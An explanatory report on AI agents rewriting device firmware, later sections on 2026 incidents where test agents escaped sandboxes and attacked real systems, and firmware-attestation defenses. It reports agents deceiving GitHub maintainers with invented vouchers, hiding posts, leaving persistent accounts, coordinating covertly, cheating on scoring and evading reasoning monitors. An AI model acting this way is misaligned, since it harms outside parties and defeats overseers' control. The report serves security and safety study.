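TechRadar's summary lists the microphone among the devices that received modified firmware, but Schlarp's own account does not. He could make the microphone's mute light give a false signal using built-in commands. Like earlier attackers who used passwords and settings, an intruder could have misled the owner without writing any firmware.

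The agent's work on the video adapter came closest to being unsupervised. Schlarp started the analysis before going to bed and woke up to a description of the device and a working update program. That is an impressive result for one night, but it did not include modified firmware.

### A repair that first broke the PC

Downtown Doug Brown's *Fixing an eMachines EL1200 BIOS bug with Claude* (2026) describes an agent rewriting a PC's system firmware, the layer that LoJax and MoonBounce infected. The motherboard, from a cheap computer sold in 2008, had a setup screen that froze when the owner installed more memory than the maker supported. Years of occasional attempts had not fixed the bug.

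Claude Opus 5 found the cause and produced a new firmware image in a little over half an hour. The code that displayed the size of each memory module could not handle such large numbers. After the owner installed the image, the computer no longer started. Six minutes after hearing this, Claude identified that it had mistakenly moved parts of the firmware that had to stay where they were.

Claude prepared a second version and, at the owner's request, tested it more carefully by running the repaired code in a small program it wrote to simulate the processor. The owner had to disconnect one pin of the memory chip with a soldering iron and restore the original firmware from a backup before trying the new version, which worked.

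The agent did almost all the analysis, but it relied on the owner to report what happened and repair the board by hand. An agent that reaches a stranger's computer over a network has nobody to help it in these ways.

### Why the PLC was harder

Part of the difference comes from the model. Forescout used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while Schlarp used Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026). But a later experiment suggests that the device matters at least as much. In *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, Zaltzman (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 the firmware of a Danfoss refrigeration controller and public notices of three flaws. The same model had struggled with the WAGO PLC, but this time it took 28 minutes and about $6 to produce an exploit that took full control of a controller in the laboratory.

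Zaltzman also had to step in, because the model kept following a wrong approach to one flaw until he redirected it and gave it a better analysis tool. Still, the job cost about a ninetieth as much as the last stage of Forescout's. The flaws were easier to exploit because they let an intruder skip the login and pass commands to the operating system, whereas Forescout had to take over a running program by corrupting its memory. Like Forescout, Zaltzman did not rewrite any firmware.

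The biggest difference is probably how the agents got in. Schlarp's devices were built to accept new firmware from the computer they were connected to, and on four of the five, Claude only had to learn how to use that route. On the PLC, it had to exploit a flaw to get in. Forescout's result therefore doesn't show that PLC firmware is safe. The attackers in Poland needed only a default account to load corrupted firmware. An agent with a working password might find that a controller accepts new firmware as readily as Schlarp's webcam.

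Documentation also helped. A manufacturer's update program is almost as good as a manual because it shows how the device receives its firmware. Forescout had an exploit for a sister model, but it was misleading where the two PLCs differed.

Claude could also see more of what the peripherals were doing, since some had built-in diagnostic commands that reported their state. On the PLC, Claude could often learn only whether the device had crashed and how long it had been running. Forescout thinks a debugger would have made failed attempts easier to understand.

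Forescout could repeat the whole experiment with Opus 5 and a fresh PLC to show how much the newer model helps. Until then, the two experiments support only the rough conclusion that current agents can rewrite the firmware of simple devices with open update routes, while devices that an agent has to break into through memory flaws were still hard for the models of early 2026.

### What researchers have found since

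A broader study from Arizona State University, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses in agents. It used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to look for flaws in the firmware of small commercial devices. The agents first identified the open-source software in the firmware, then checked whether it still had flaws that its developers had already fixed, and also looked for new ones.

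The agents found real flaws but also reported false ones. One agent saw blank encryption keys in the firmware and reported that the device's Bluetooth encryption was broken. It then examined recorded Bluetooth traffic, found that the device did not use encryption and never ran that code, and withdrew the report. Without tests like this and proper tools for reading machine code, the agents mostly guessed.

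Testing often required people. One agent asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic, suggested specific models, and needed someone to handle the hardware. Firmware can also be tested by emulation, which means running it in software that imitates the device. Emulation takes a lot of work to set up, and Bajaj and colleagues think agents could help with it next. *FirmCure* (June 2026) describes a system that uses agents to set up emulation for Linux-based devices, and presents it as a way for makers to find flaws before attackers do. Attackers could also use emulation to practice, since a failed attempt would not ruin a device.

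### Defenders use the same skills

In 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI assistant had saved its security team about a week in finding flaws in widely used start-up software. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) went further, using agents to search the code of roots of trust for flaws. A flaw there is especially serious because all later checks depend on that code, and the maker cannot change the parts built into the chip.

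The Mjolnir system divides the work among several agents. One summarizes the project's design, others each examine one file, and a reviewer rejects weak reports. Another agent then tries to use the project's own test software to demonstrate each remaining flaw. This agent is not allowed to change the code under examination, because it could otherwise create the flaw it is supposed to demonstrate.

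MacDonald and colleagues ran Mjolnir on code from three open-source projects, including OpenTitan, whose chips are in Chromebooks. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 reports as previously unknown security flaws, but the number of distinct flaws is lower because Mjolnir found some of them again in later runs. When more than one maintainer assessed a report for the main test, they agreed on whether it described a flaw only about half the time, and the researchers settled the disputes.

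Mjolnir also misses many flaws. In a test on 34 flaws that maintainers had since fixed, it found 10 using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 using Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents initially spotted 18, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. A clean result from one scan is therefore weak evidence that firmware is safe. Repeating the scan helps, because most of the issues found across five runs with Flash appeared in only one run.

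Scans of the most closely studied firmware cost about $8 to $180, depending on the model, but the cheapest scans found only one flaw on average. Three projects already use Mjolnir to check proposed code changes, and it examined more than 800 of them in four months.

Unlike Forescout's Claude, defenders have the source code, the design documents and a way to test without risking a device. They can also remove a flaw before the product ships. But these advantages do little for equipment already in service, because finding a flaw in a PLC's firmware helps only if the maker fixes it and the owner installs the fix.

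### Bricking as an obstacle and as a harm

In these accounts, agents' work altered the permanent memory of five devices. The webcam and the key light kept working, but the WAGO PLC, the old PC and a Microsoft Surface laptop stopped, at least at first. The sample is very small, and people are more likely to write about a computer that an AI has destroyed than about one it has left working. Even so, bricking is a common result when an agent works on firmware it does not fully understand.

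Each mistake could expose an intruder who is trying to gain a hidden foothold. The WAGO PLC crashed repeatedly during Claude's attempts. In a plant, each crash would interrupt control of the process, and someone would probably investigate. Forescout expects AI-written exploits to leave signs like repeated crashes and unusual outgoing traffic, which network monitoring can detect.

Intruders can avoid most of this by buying the same model and practicing on it first. Anyone can buy PLCs and webcams, and once an agent has worked out how to change one, the same method should work on others of that model with the same firmware version. The intruder needs money, a delivery address and someone to plug the device in. A criminal group can arrange these easily, but an AI agent acting without human help would find it harder.

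### Self-spreading malware or an honest mistake

Schlarp and Forescout drew different lessons from their experiments. Schlarp worries about self-spreading malware that uses an AI model running elsewhere to study the accessories and industrial equipment near each infected computer, then installs itself in their firmware. He thinks this has been prevented so far because someone had to analyze each device model separately and needed the device itself for testing. Agents can now do the analysis, and malware can test on the devices already connected to the infected computer.

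*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates part of what he describes. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. This one used an openly available language model to plan a separate attack on each target in an isolated network of 33 machines, including small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The small devices gave the worm access but could not run the model, so the copies there sent their requests to infected computers with powerful graphics processors.

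The worm is good evidence that AI-driven malware can spread, but weaker evidence for Schlarp's full scenario. The researchers had set up the machines with common security flaws, and they measured spread between machines, not changes to firmware. The worm also ran on a much smaller model than Opus 5. Malware that relied on Opus 5 would need an account, which Anthropic could close.

Schlarp's point about testing is only partly right, because an infected computer gives an agent hardware to test on but no soldering iron to repair what it breaks. A worm could still accept some losses. If it ruined a few webcams while learning how to infect a popular model, their owners would probably assume the cameras had simply failed. His worry seems realistic within a few years for common accessories with unsigned updates, but much less so for PLCs that an agent has to break into.

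His scenario also assumes that a person releases the malware. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent that copies itself on its own initiative faces additional barriers.

Forescout thinks the more immediate risk is "an authorized agent taking the wrong action on a physical system". The Surface laptop is a better example of this than Forescout's own accident, because the researchers had asked Claude to attack the PLC. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Surface Flaw Allowed Unprotected Devices To Be Bricked*, a security researcher asked Microsoft's Copilot to adjust the screen's brightness. The script it wrote overwrote the firmware of a small controller inside the laptop, which then stopped working. This could happen only because the owner had switched off Secure Boot and a related protection. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

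Authorized agents have also made serious mistakes on ordinary computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code erased a website's live database after a setup error on a new laptop. The owner recovered the data with the hosting company's help. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that another coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in nine seconds. A bricked controller can be harder to restore than a database, and the process it runs may have to stop in the meantime.

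Forescout's concern has more direct evidence than Schlarp's, but that evidence comes from laptops and databases, not plants. How soon the concern matters for a plant depends on whether the owner lets an agent write to controllers at all. Forescout was comparing error with an agent that decides to attack by itself. That comparison leaves out people who use AI to attack controllers, a threat US agencies had already warned about in August.

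A mistake of this kind would not give an AI agent hidden persistence in a device. Signature checks and secure boot would make many such accidents less likely and would block much of the malware that Schlarp fears. But they would not stop an authorized agent from installing a genuine update on the wrong controller, or on the right one while the pump is running.

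## Have AI agents tried to persist or gone beyond their task unprompted?

AI agents have gone beyond their assigned tasks unprompted. During security tests in 2026, agents broke into real organizations' systems and left accounts and programs that outlasted their sessions. Investigators who studied the agents' reasoning concluded that the agents were trying to finish their tasks, or cheat on them, rather than keep themselves running. The footholds were in online accounts and on ordinary servers, not in firmware.

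### The UK tests of July 2026

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a security exercise. Seven models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

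The most serious run lasted more than 30 hours. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarizes AISI's technical report, the agent could not find a way into the simulated network and searched GitHub for names from the fictional scenario. It found two unrelated developers and mistook them for part of the exercise. It then offered one project a bug fix containing malicious code and invented other people to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

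Another GitHub user, who suspected the code was malicious, ran it in an isolated container to see what it did. The agent briefly had full control of that container. Chaos Labs reports that the agent tried to establish persistence there and watched for GitHub credentials, but obtained nothing. Of all the actions in these tests, this was the closest to what defenders call persistence.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The instructions listed which networks the agents could attack but did not forbid them to deceive people or explain how they could use the internet. In several runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended way in, so the agent had reason to believe that no permitted solution existed.

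Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Open access explains how the agents could reach real people, but it can't fully explain the attacks, because some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions and most runs had no such incident. The choice of model also mattered.

AISI found no real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Its general network monitoring triggered an alert on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. By then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the agents as they worked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of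 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

### Access that passed from one agent to another

One Mythos 5 agent left a GitHub access token, which works like a password, on a public page. Agents in separate runs found it, took over the account and used it to exchange messages. The first agent had also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files. OpenAI (2026) confirms that its GPT-5.6 Sol model also used a token that another laboratory's agent had left behind. SC Media reports that one agent appealed when GitHub suspended its account.

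AISI's tests made it possible for later agents to use an earlier agent's foothold, though nobody had planned this. The institute ran the same exercise many times, and the agents' notes were on a public website that all of them could search, so no agent needed its own memory of earlier runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models went much further earlier that month. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. As in the British tests, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, but here the agents were not supposed to have any internet access.

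According to OpenAI's technical report, the events began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the store. One created a lasting user account, and others installed plugins that let them keep running commands there. The agents' heavy use crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI's staff then found the account and the plugins, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store.

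By July 8, agents had set up a new message board in the rebuilt store and found another way onto the internet. They did this through other weaknesses, without the old account or plugins. Rebuilding a server also doesn't change what a model has learned, and the model that drove most of the activity had been in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI thinks that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels, which probably made the idea come more readily.

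Between July 10 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers by using passwords they had found on the public internet and exploiting flaws in the company's systems. On some of the servers, they left a program that kept collecting new instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

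On July 19, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI observes that agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target" because they could create a credential this way at any time.

An alert on June 27 led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, but the staff on call let the test continue. The tests stopped after another alert on July 19, which followed unusual use of the store's credentials. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, reinstalled the machines it knew they had compromised and began rebuilding the affected systems.

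### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic added a fourth in a September assessment, after discovering that its first search had missed some runs with internet access.

| Model | Runs | What the agent did |
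|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognizing that it was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials leaked from one of them |
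| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

In all seven runs, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. OpenAI reports a similar accident with one of its own models, which attacked a real website because it had the same name as a fictional target. An outside company, Irregular, ran the tests in both cases.

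In its July report, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it met was part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic put more of the blame on the model, describing the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness in pursuit of the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed, because the model continued the attack in most replays.

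Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, too, treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. Another set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

### How often agents leave a sandbox

The incidents don't establish a general rate. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, but many of the runs reviewed probably had no working internet connection. In AISI's tests, every agent had a working connection, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five.

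Controlled tests allow a fairer comparison between models. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They deliberately weakened each sandbox and put something useful for the task outside it. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to do something misaligned far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

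Newer Claude models also did better in a simulated hacking exercise that recreated elements of Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

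There is less evidence from ordinary work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI suspended a limited internal trial of a model that kept looking for ways around its sandbox when earlier models would have stopped. In a September document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and says the misbehavior served the user's task rather than an independent goal. A model in wide use can still produce many cases at that rate.

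### Persistence as a goal or as a by-product

OpenAI calls the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack "highly persistent", meaning that it keeps working on a hard problem for a long time, not that it keeps its access to a device. In these incidents, the first kind of persistence led to the second, because agents that kept working on a task collected accounts and passwords as they went.

The test that set off the attack, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Most agents had already worked out the correct flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test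 had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's findings also fit poorly with the idea that the agents wanted to survive. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs, so that other agents could learn from the results, and several crashed or ended their sessions this way. Activity against Hugging Face dropped when many runs ended on July 12, including those of the main coordinators. An agent that wanted to keep running would have had good reason to avoid such experiments and to prepare for the end of its run.

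OpenAI did see behavior closer to seeking access for its own sake. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered credentials and other capabilities that might help the group. The group was still trying to beat the test, but an agent that collects access in case it proves useful is harder to predict than one looking for a particular answer. An outsider would also find it hard to tell such an agent from one that sought access for its own sake.

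Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because much of it comes from what the models wrote while reasoning. Anthropic revised its July account because it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. METR's investigators had six days and delegated much of their reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

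If persistence is a by-product rather than a goal, developers can reduce it by removing impossible tasks, stating what is out of bounds and giving an agent an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software its customers get. Instructions would probably have less effect on an agent that had continued access as a goal in itself. The motive makes little difference to the owner of a compromised server, because a forgotten administrator account is open to the next intruder either way.

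### Can agents copy themselves?

An agent that could copy its own model to another computer would persist more completely than one with any of these footholds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* showed in May 2026 that three freely downloadable Qwen models could do this in a test. Each broke into a vulnerable server and copied over its weights and the software it needed to run. The copies then did the same to new targets, and the researchers demonstrated a chain of three such steps.

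The researchers assigned the models this task and provided the vulnerable servers, so the result is evidence of what the models can do, not of what they would do unprompted. It also applies most directly to models whose weights an agent can access. A model that a company runs on its own servers normally can't access its weights file. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude did not try to copy itself elsewhere.

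Even the smallest of the three Qwen models, with 27 billion parameters, is far too large for a microcontroller. The newest work, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), mostly studies much smaller models, with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters. Such a model writes out a program that trains a new model to write the same program again, instead of copying its own weights. The largest of these models would need only 0.6 MB at 4 bits per parameter, so its weights could fit on many microcontrollers. But the simplest version only repeats this loop, and each new generation needs a computer that can train it. The work demonstrates a principle, and such a model is far from an agent that could operate a pump.

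To show that an agent is inclined to preserve itself, researchers would need a case where it copied itself when doing so didn't help with its task or even hindered it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it. An agent that copied itself in that scenario might just be doing its job.

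### What firmware would have added

None of the footholds in these incidents was in firmware, and no agent described here changed firmware unprompted in order to persist. Forescout's experiment came closest, when Claude destroyed a PLC while trying to build an implant, but the researchers had asked for the implant.

This absence is weak evidence about what agents would do elsewhere. The incidents took place mainly on virtual machines and cloud services, where agents encounter few devices whose firmware they could change. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, but its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that altered a device on a local network. Even if none of AISI's 122 runs included an attempt on firmware, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

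In these incidents, the agents found uses for internet access, working credentials and places to leave messages, all of which they got through ordinary accounts and servers. Changing a device's firmware would have taken more work and risked breaking the device, and it would not have brought the agents closer to a flag. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the agents would have gained little from a change that survived for years.

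Firmware could have given the agents a foothold that survived a server being reinstalled, but they returned within days of OpenAI's first clean-up without using one. The second response was more effective partly because OpenAI also stopped running the model on July 25, which would have left no agent to return to a firmware implant.

Unlike a GitHub account, a controller lets an agent affect physical equipment, but none of these tasks required that. An agent with a long-running job at a plant, however, might be told to keep a process at a certain output. A lasting change to a controller might help it do so, and the agent could make that change without any wish to persist.

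## How can an owner check that a device runs the right firmware?

An owner can check firmware when a device receives an update, each time it starts, and on request while it runs. These checks make a hidden implant much harder to install and keep on equipment built for them, but many industrial controllers don't support them. The checks also give little protection against wrong settings or unwanted control logic, which attackers have usually used to do damage in plants.

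For an owner worried about AI agents, the main attraction is that these checks work without anyone monitoring the model.

### Protect, detect, recover

NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193) recommend that makers of computers and network equipment protect firmware from unauthorized changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and make it possible to recover a working copy. The final version (Regenscheid, 2018) has the same three aims as the detailed draft NIST published in 2017.

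The draft sets requirements for each component separately, because one computer can contain tens or even hundreds of microcontrollers, each with its own firmware. Each duty depends on a root of trust. An attack that corrupts the firmware must not, by itself, corrupt the root of trust meant to detect the damage.

| Check | When it happens | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed update | Before the device stores new firmware | The file came from someone with the signing key, and nobody has changed it since |
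| Version check | Before the device stores new firmware | The new version is not older than the device allows |
| Secure boot | At every start | The firmware about to run has a valid signature |
| Measured boot | At every start | Nothing by itself; it keeps a record for later comparison |
| Remote attestation | Whenever the owner asks | The firmware matched the expected copy when the device measured it |
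| Runtime attestation | While the program runs | The program has not left its permitted paths |

### Signed updates

To sign an update, the maker computes a digest of the firmware file, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and uses a private key to create a signature for it. The device holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. When an update arrives, the device computes the digest again and checks it against the signature. Under the NIST draft, the device must complete this check before it finishes writing the new firmware to permanent memory.

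Signature checks on updates protect firmware only if there is no other way to write to the memory that stores it. NIST therefore wants signed updates to be the only way to change firmware, except when an authorized person is physically at the device. The LoJax malware wrote directly to PCs' firmware chips, so a signature check on updates would not have stopped it.

A valid signature also shows only where a file came from. *CROSSCON* (2024), a paper on security for connected devices, notes that a signature guarantees nothing about the update's logic, and that updates often bundle code from several developers. If an intruder, or an AI agent working on the maker's software, adds unwanted code before the maker signs the file, every device will accept the file.

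### Old versions with valid signatures

The attackers in Lviv installed a genuine older version of the heating controllers' firmware. A device can block such downgrades by storing the lowest version number it will accept in a hardware counter that can only go up. When the maker fixes a serious flaw, the update raises the counter, and the device then rejects the flawed versions even though their signatures are still valid.

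Under the draft, devices should be able to prevent unauthorized downgrades to versions with known weaknesses. It permits authorized downgrades because returning to an old version may be the only way to recover from a faulty update. This exception is particularly useful in plants, where engineers may need to return to the version with which they tested the process. An owner who allows downgrades has to control carefully who can approve them, and an AI agent that also installs updates probably shouldn't have that authority.

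### Secure boot

Secure boot repeats the signature check every time the device starts. *RTFM* (2024), a study of platforms for internet-connected devices, describes the usual sequence. The processor first runs a small program built into the chip, which nobody can change. This program checks the signature of the boot loader, which prepares the device to run. The boot loader then checks the signature of the main firmware before starting it. Altered firmware therefore fails the check at the next start, however it got onto the device.

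Elgato's key light checked signatures only during updates, so it didn't have secure boot. The comparison of Cisco firewalls with and without secure boot suggests, but doesn't prove, that secure boot protects the lowest layer.

PCs have two features of this kind that people often confuse. Intel Boot Guard checks the first part of the system firmware. Secure Boot, with capital letters, checks what the firmware loads afterwards, such as the operating system's loader. Binarly (2025) lists both, together with measured boot, among the main ways to ensure that a computer starts in a known good state.

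Secure boot is weaker on equipment that rarely restarts. If someone changes a PLC's stored firmware in March and the plant next restarts it in November, secure boot cannot detect the change for eight months. Secure boot also depends on the maker closing any debugging connections. *RTFM* warns that someone may be able to use an open one to change or add keys.

### When a check fails

A device that does not run altered firmware blocks the implant, but it also stops working until someone restores the firmware. This is acceptable for a laptop, but it may not be for a PLC that controls a running process. Secure boot without a way to recover could help an attacker who only wants to cause an outage, because corrupting the firmware would stop the device.

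For the third duty, recovery, the NIST draft says that a successful attack on the firmware must not, by itself, make it unrecoverable. The device should be able to get an authentic copy, from its own memory or elsewhere, and check the copy's signature before installing it. A copy stored on the device needs separate protection from the firmware in use. A protected spare copy might have let the controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms repair themselves.

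The draft also covers settings and other critical data, which are harder to check. A maker knows exactly what its firmware should contain, but owners are meant to change settings. A device can check that a value is within a valid range or matches a stored digest, but it usually can't determine whether an engineer meant to set a tank's level to half full or nearly full.

### Measured boot

Measured boot doesn't block anything. It records what the device started, so that another computer can judge it later. Before each stage of the start-up hands over control, it computes a digest of the next stage and adds it to a register in a protected chip. On PCs and servers, this chip is usually a trusted platform module, or TPM. *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring PC firmware, explains how the TPM combines each new entry with the register's previous value:

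new value = H(previous value, digest of the next stage).

The function H computes a digest. With three stages, the register's final value depends on all three digests and their order. Software can add entries but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. If the second stage has changed, code that runs later can't remove evidence of the change from the record.

To report the record, the TPM signs the register's value together with a number that the other computer has just sent. That computer must also check that the signing key belongs to the TPM of the machine it is asking about, or it might accept a correct report from a different machine.

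### How remote attestation works

The report that a TPM signs is one form of remote attestation, but simpler devices can provide attestation without a TPM. Both are better than asking a device for its version number, because altered firmware can display a false one, as iLOBleed did on HP servers. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes the usual exchange between the device and the verifier, the computer that checks it.

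1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, n.
2. A protected part of the device computes a digest H(M) of its program memory M. It then uses a secret key K to compute a code from n and the digest.
3. The device returns the code.
4. The verifier compares it with the code it expects.

In the simplest version, the code is a message authentication code, or MAC, which only someone with the key can compute:

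response = MAC_K(n, H(M)).

The verifier also has K and the digest D of the correct firmware. It computes MAC_K(n, D) and compares it with the response. If they match, H(M) equals D, so the device's memory held the expected firmware. Changing even one byte of M changes the digest, so the codes would not match.

The number n must be fresh because otherwise a device could save a correct response from before someone changed its firmware and send it again afterwards. A long random number is very unlikely to repeat. If a verifier sent a random 128-bit number every second for 20 years, the chance of any repeat would be less than one in a billion billion.

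The firmware being checked must not be able to read the key K, because the expected digest D is usually not secret. Altered firmware that could read K could compute MAC_K(n, D) without measuring anything, and the verifier would accept the result. Joia Neto and colleagues explain that attestation therefore usually relies on hardware that keeps the key away from ordinary software.

### Keeping the key safe in small chips and large ones

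A separate TPM may cost too much for a device that runs on a cheap microcontroller. DICE, a standard from the industry's Trusted Computing Group, needs much less hardware. The chip holds a secret that is unique to it. At each start, unchangeable code combines this secret with a digest of the first layer of firmware:

derived secret = MAC_S(H(first layer)),

where S is the chip's own secret. The code passes the derived secret to the first layer and locks S away until the next start. The first layer can do the same for the next one.

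With DICE, the firmware holds a key that depends on the firmware's own code. If someone changes the first layer of firmware, the chip derives a different secret, and the device can no longer produce the responses that the owner's verifier expects. Legitimate updates also change the derived secrets, so the owner has to update their records to match.

Caliptra applies similar ideas to data centers. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started this open design for a root of trust, which chipmakers can build into processors and AI accelerators. Because the root of trust is inside the main chip, it does not depend on a separate component on the motherboard. Anyone can inspect the design for flaws, which is useful because a maker cannot change code in read-only memory after the chip leaves the factory. Neither DICE nor Caliptra helps with a PLC whose chip was built without them.

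### Attestation on a PLC

In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested whether PLCs could handle frequent attestation. They used seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers. Five were the devices under test and ran OpenPLC, an open-source software PLC. The design aims to withstand future quantum computers, which could forge the signatures in common use today. Signatures that resist such attacks take more computing. In an earlier study of OpenPLC, creating them took 88% to 99% of each exchange's time.

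AMORT-V1 avoids most of the work of signing each report separately. Each PLC protects its reports with a MAC, which is quick to compute, and a central computer signs a summary of many reports at once. With 4,096 reports in a batch, the central computer did 90 times less work per report than when it signed each one, or 878 times less when it also had to save a permanent log. However, batching can delay the discovery of a missing report, by almost 14 minutes if five PLCs each report once a second.

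A MAC is also weak as evidence, because the central computer shares the PLC's key and could have forged the report. That may not matter to an owner, but it would to an investigator or a regulator. Das and colleagues solve this by having the PLC add a second code, made with a key that it reveals only after the central computer has signed the batch. Outsiders can then check the code, which the central computer could not have forged before signing.

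Producing the reports hardly affected control. The test PLC met its 10-millisecond deadline in all 210,000 cycles, and its slowest response took about 0.3 milliseconds. But these reports used a small stored summary of the software instead of measuring all of it again. Computing a digest of the whole installation, 355 MB in 6,239 files, took 0.39 seconds when the data was already in working memory and 8.35 seconds, or 835 control cycles, when it was not. A measurement that slow would have to run in the background, so the result would not describe the software at a single moment.

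The design also depends on the program that takes the measurements being trustworthy, but no hardware protects that program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PLCs have the resources to send frequent reports, but it is not good evidence that an owner can trust the contents.

### Correct firmware can still misbehave

A correct digest shows that the right firmware is on the device, but not that the device is running it as the maker intended. A digest of the stored firmware would not have revealed Triton, for example, which changed only the running copy.

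An intruder can misuse firmware without adding any code. When a program calls one of its functions, it saves in working memory the address where it should continue afterwards. If a flaw lets an intruder overwrite that address, the intruder can make the processor jump elsewhere and run genuine instructions in an order the programmer never intended. Jakkamsetti, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *EILID* that ordinary attestation can't detect this because the code has not changed.

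EILID is designed for the simplest microcontrollers, with at most 64 KB of memory. It keeps a second copy of each return address in protected memory and compares the two whenever a function ends. If they differ, it resets the device. It builds on an earlier design that blocks all changes to the program except authorized updates.

*RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) uses a feature of some newer Arm processors. The processor computes a short cryptographic tag for each return address and stops with an error if the tag no longer matches the address. Protected software then records the failure and includes it in later attestation reports, so the owner can learn about an attempted intrusion even after the device has restarted. On a simulated device, RunPBA stopped both test attacks, which had succeeded without it.

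PEARTS, the design by Joia Neto and colleagues, proves that a particular function, such as one that reads a water level, ran correctly and produced a particular result. Earlier designs of this kind did not allow the function to be interrupted, which is a problem on a device with other urgent work. PEARTS allows interruptions, but reports how long they lasted and whether other software interfered. A proof like this could make it harder to feed operators old sensor readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, if the sensor's own chip produced the proof.

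| Design | Hardware needed | Test platform | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
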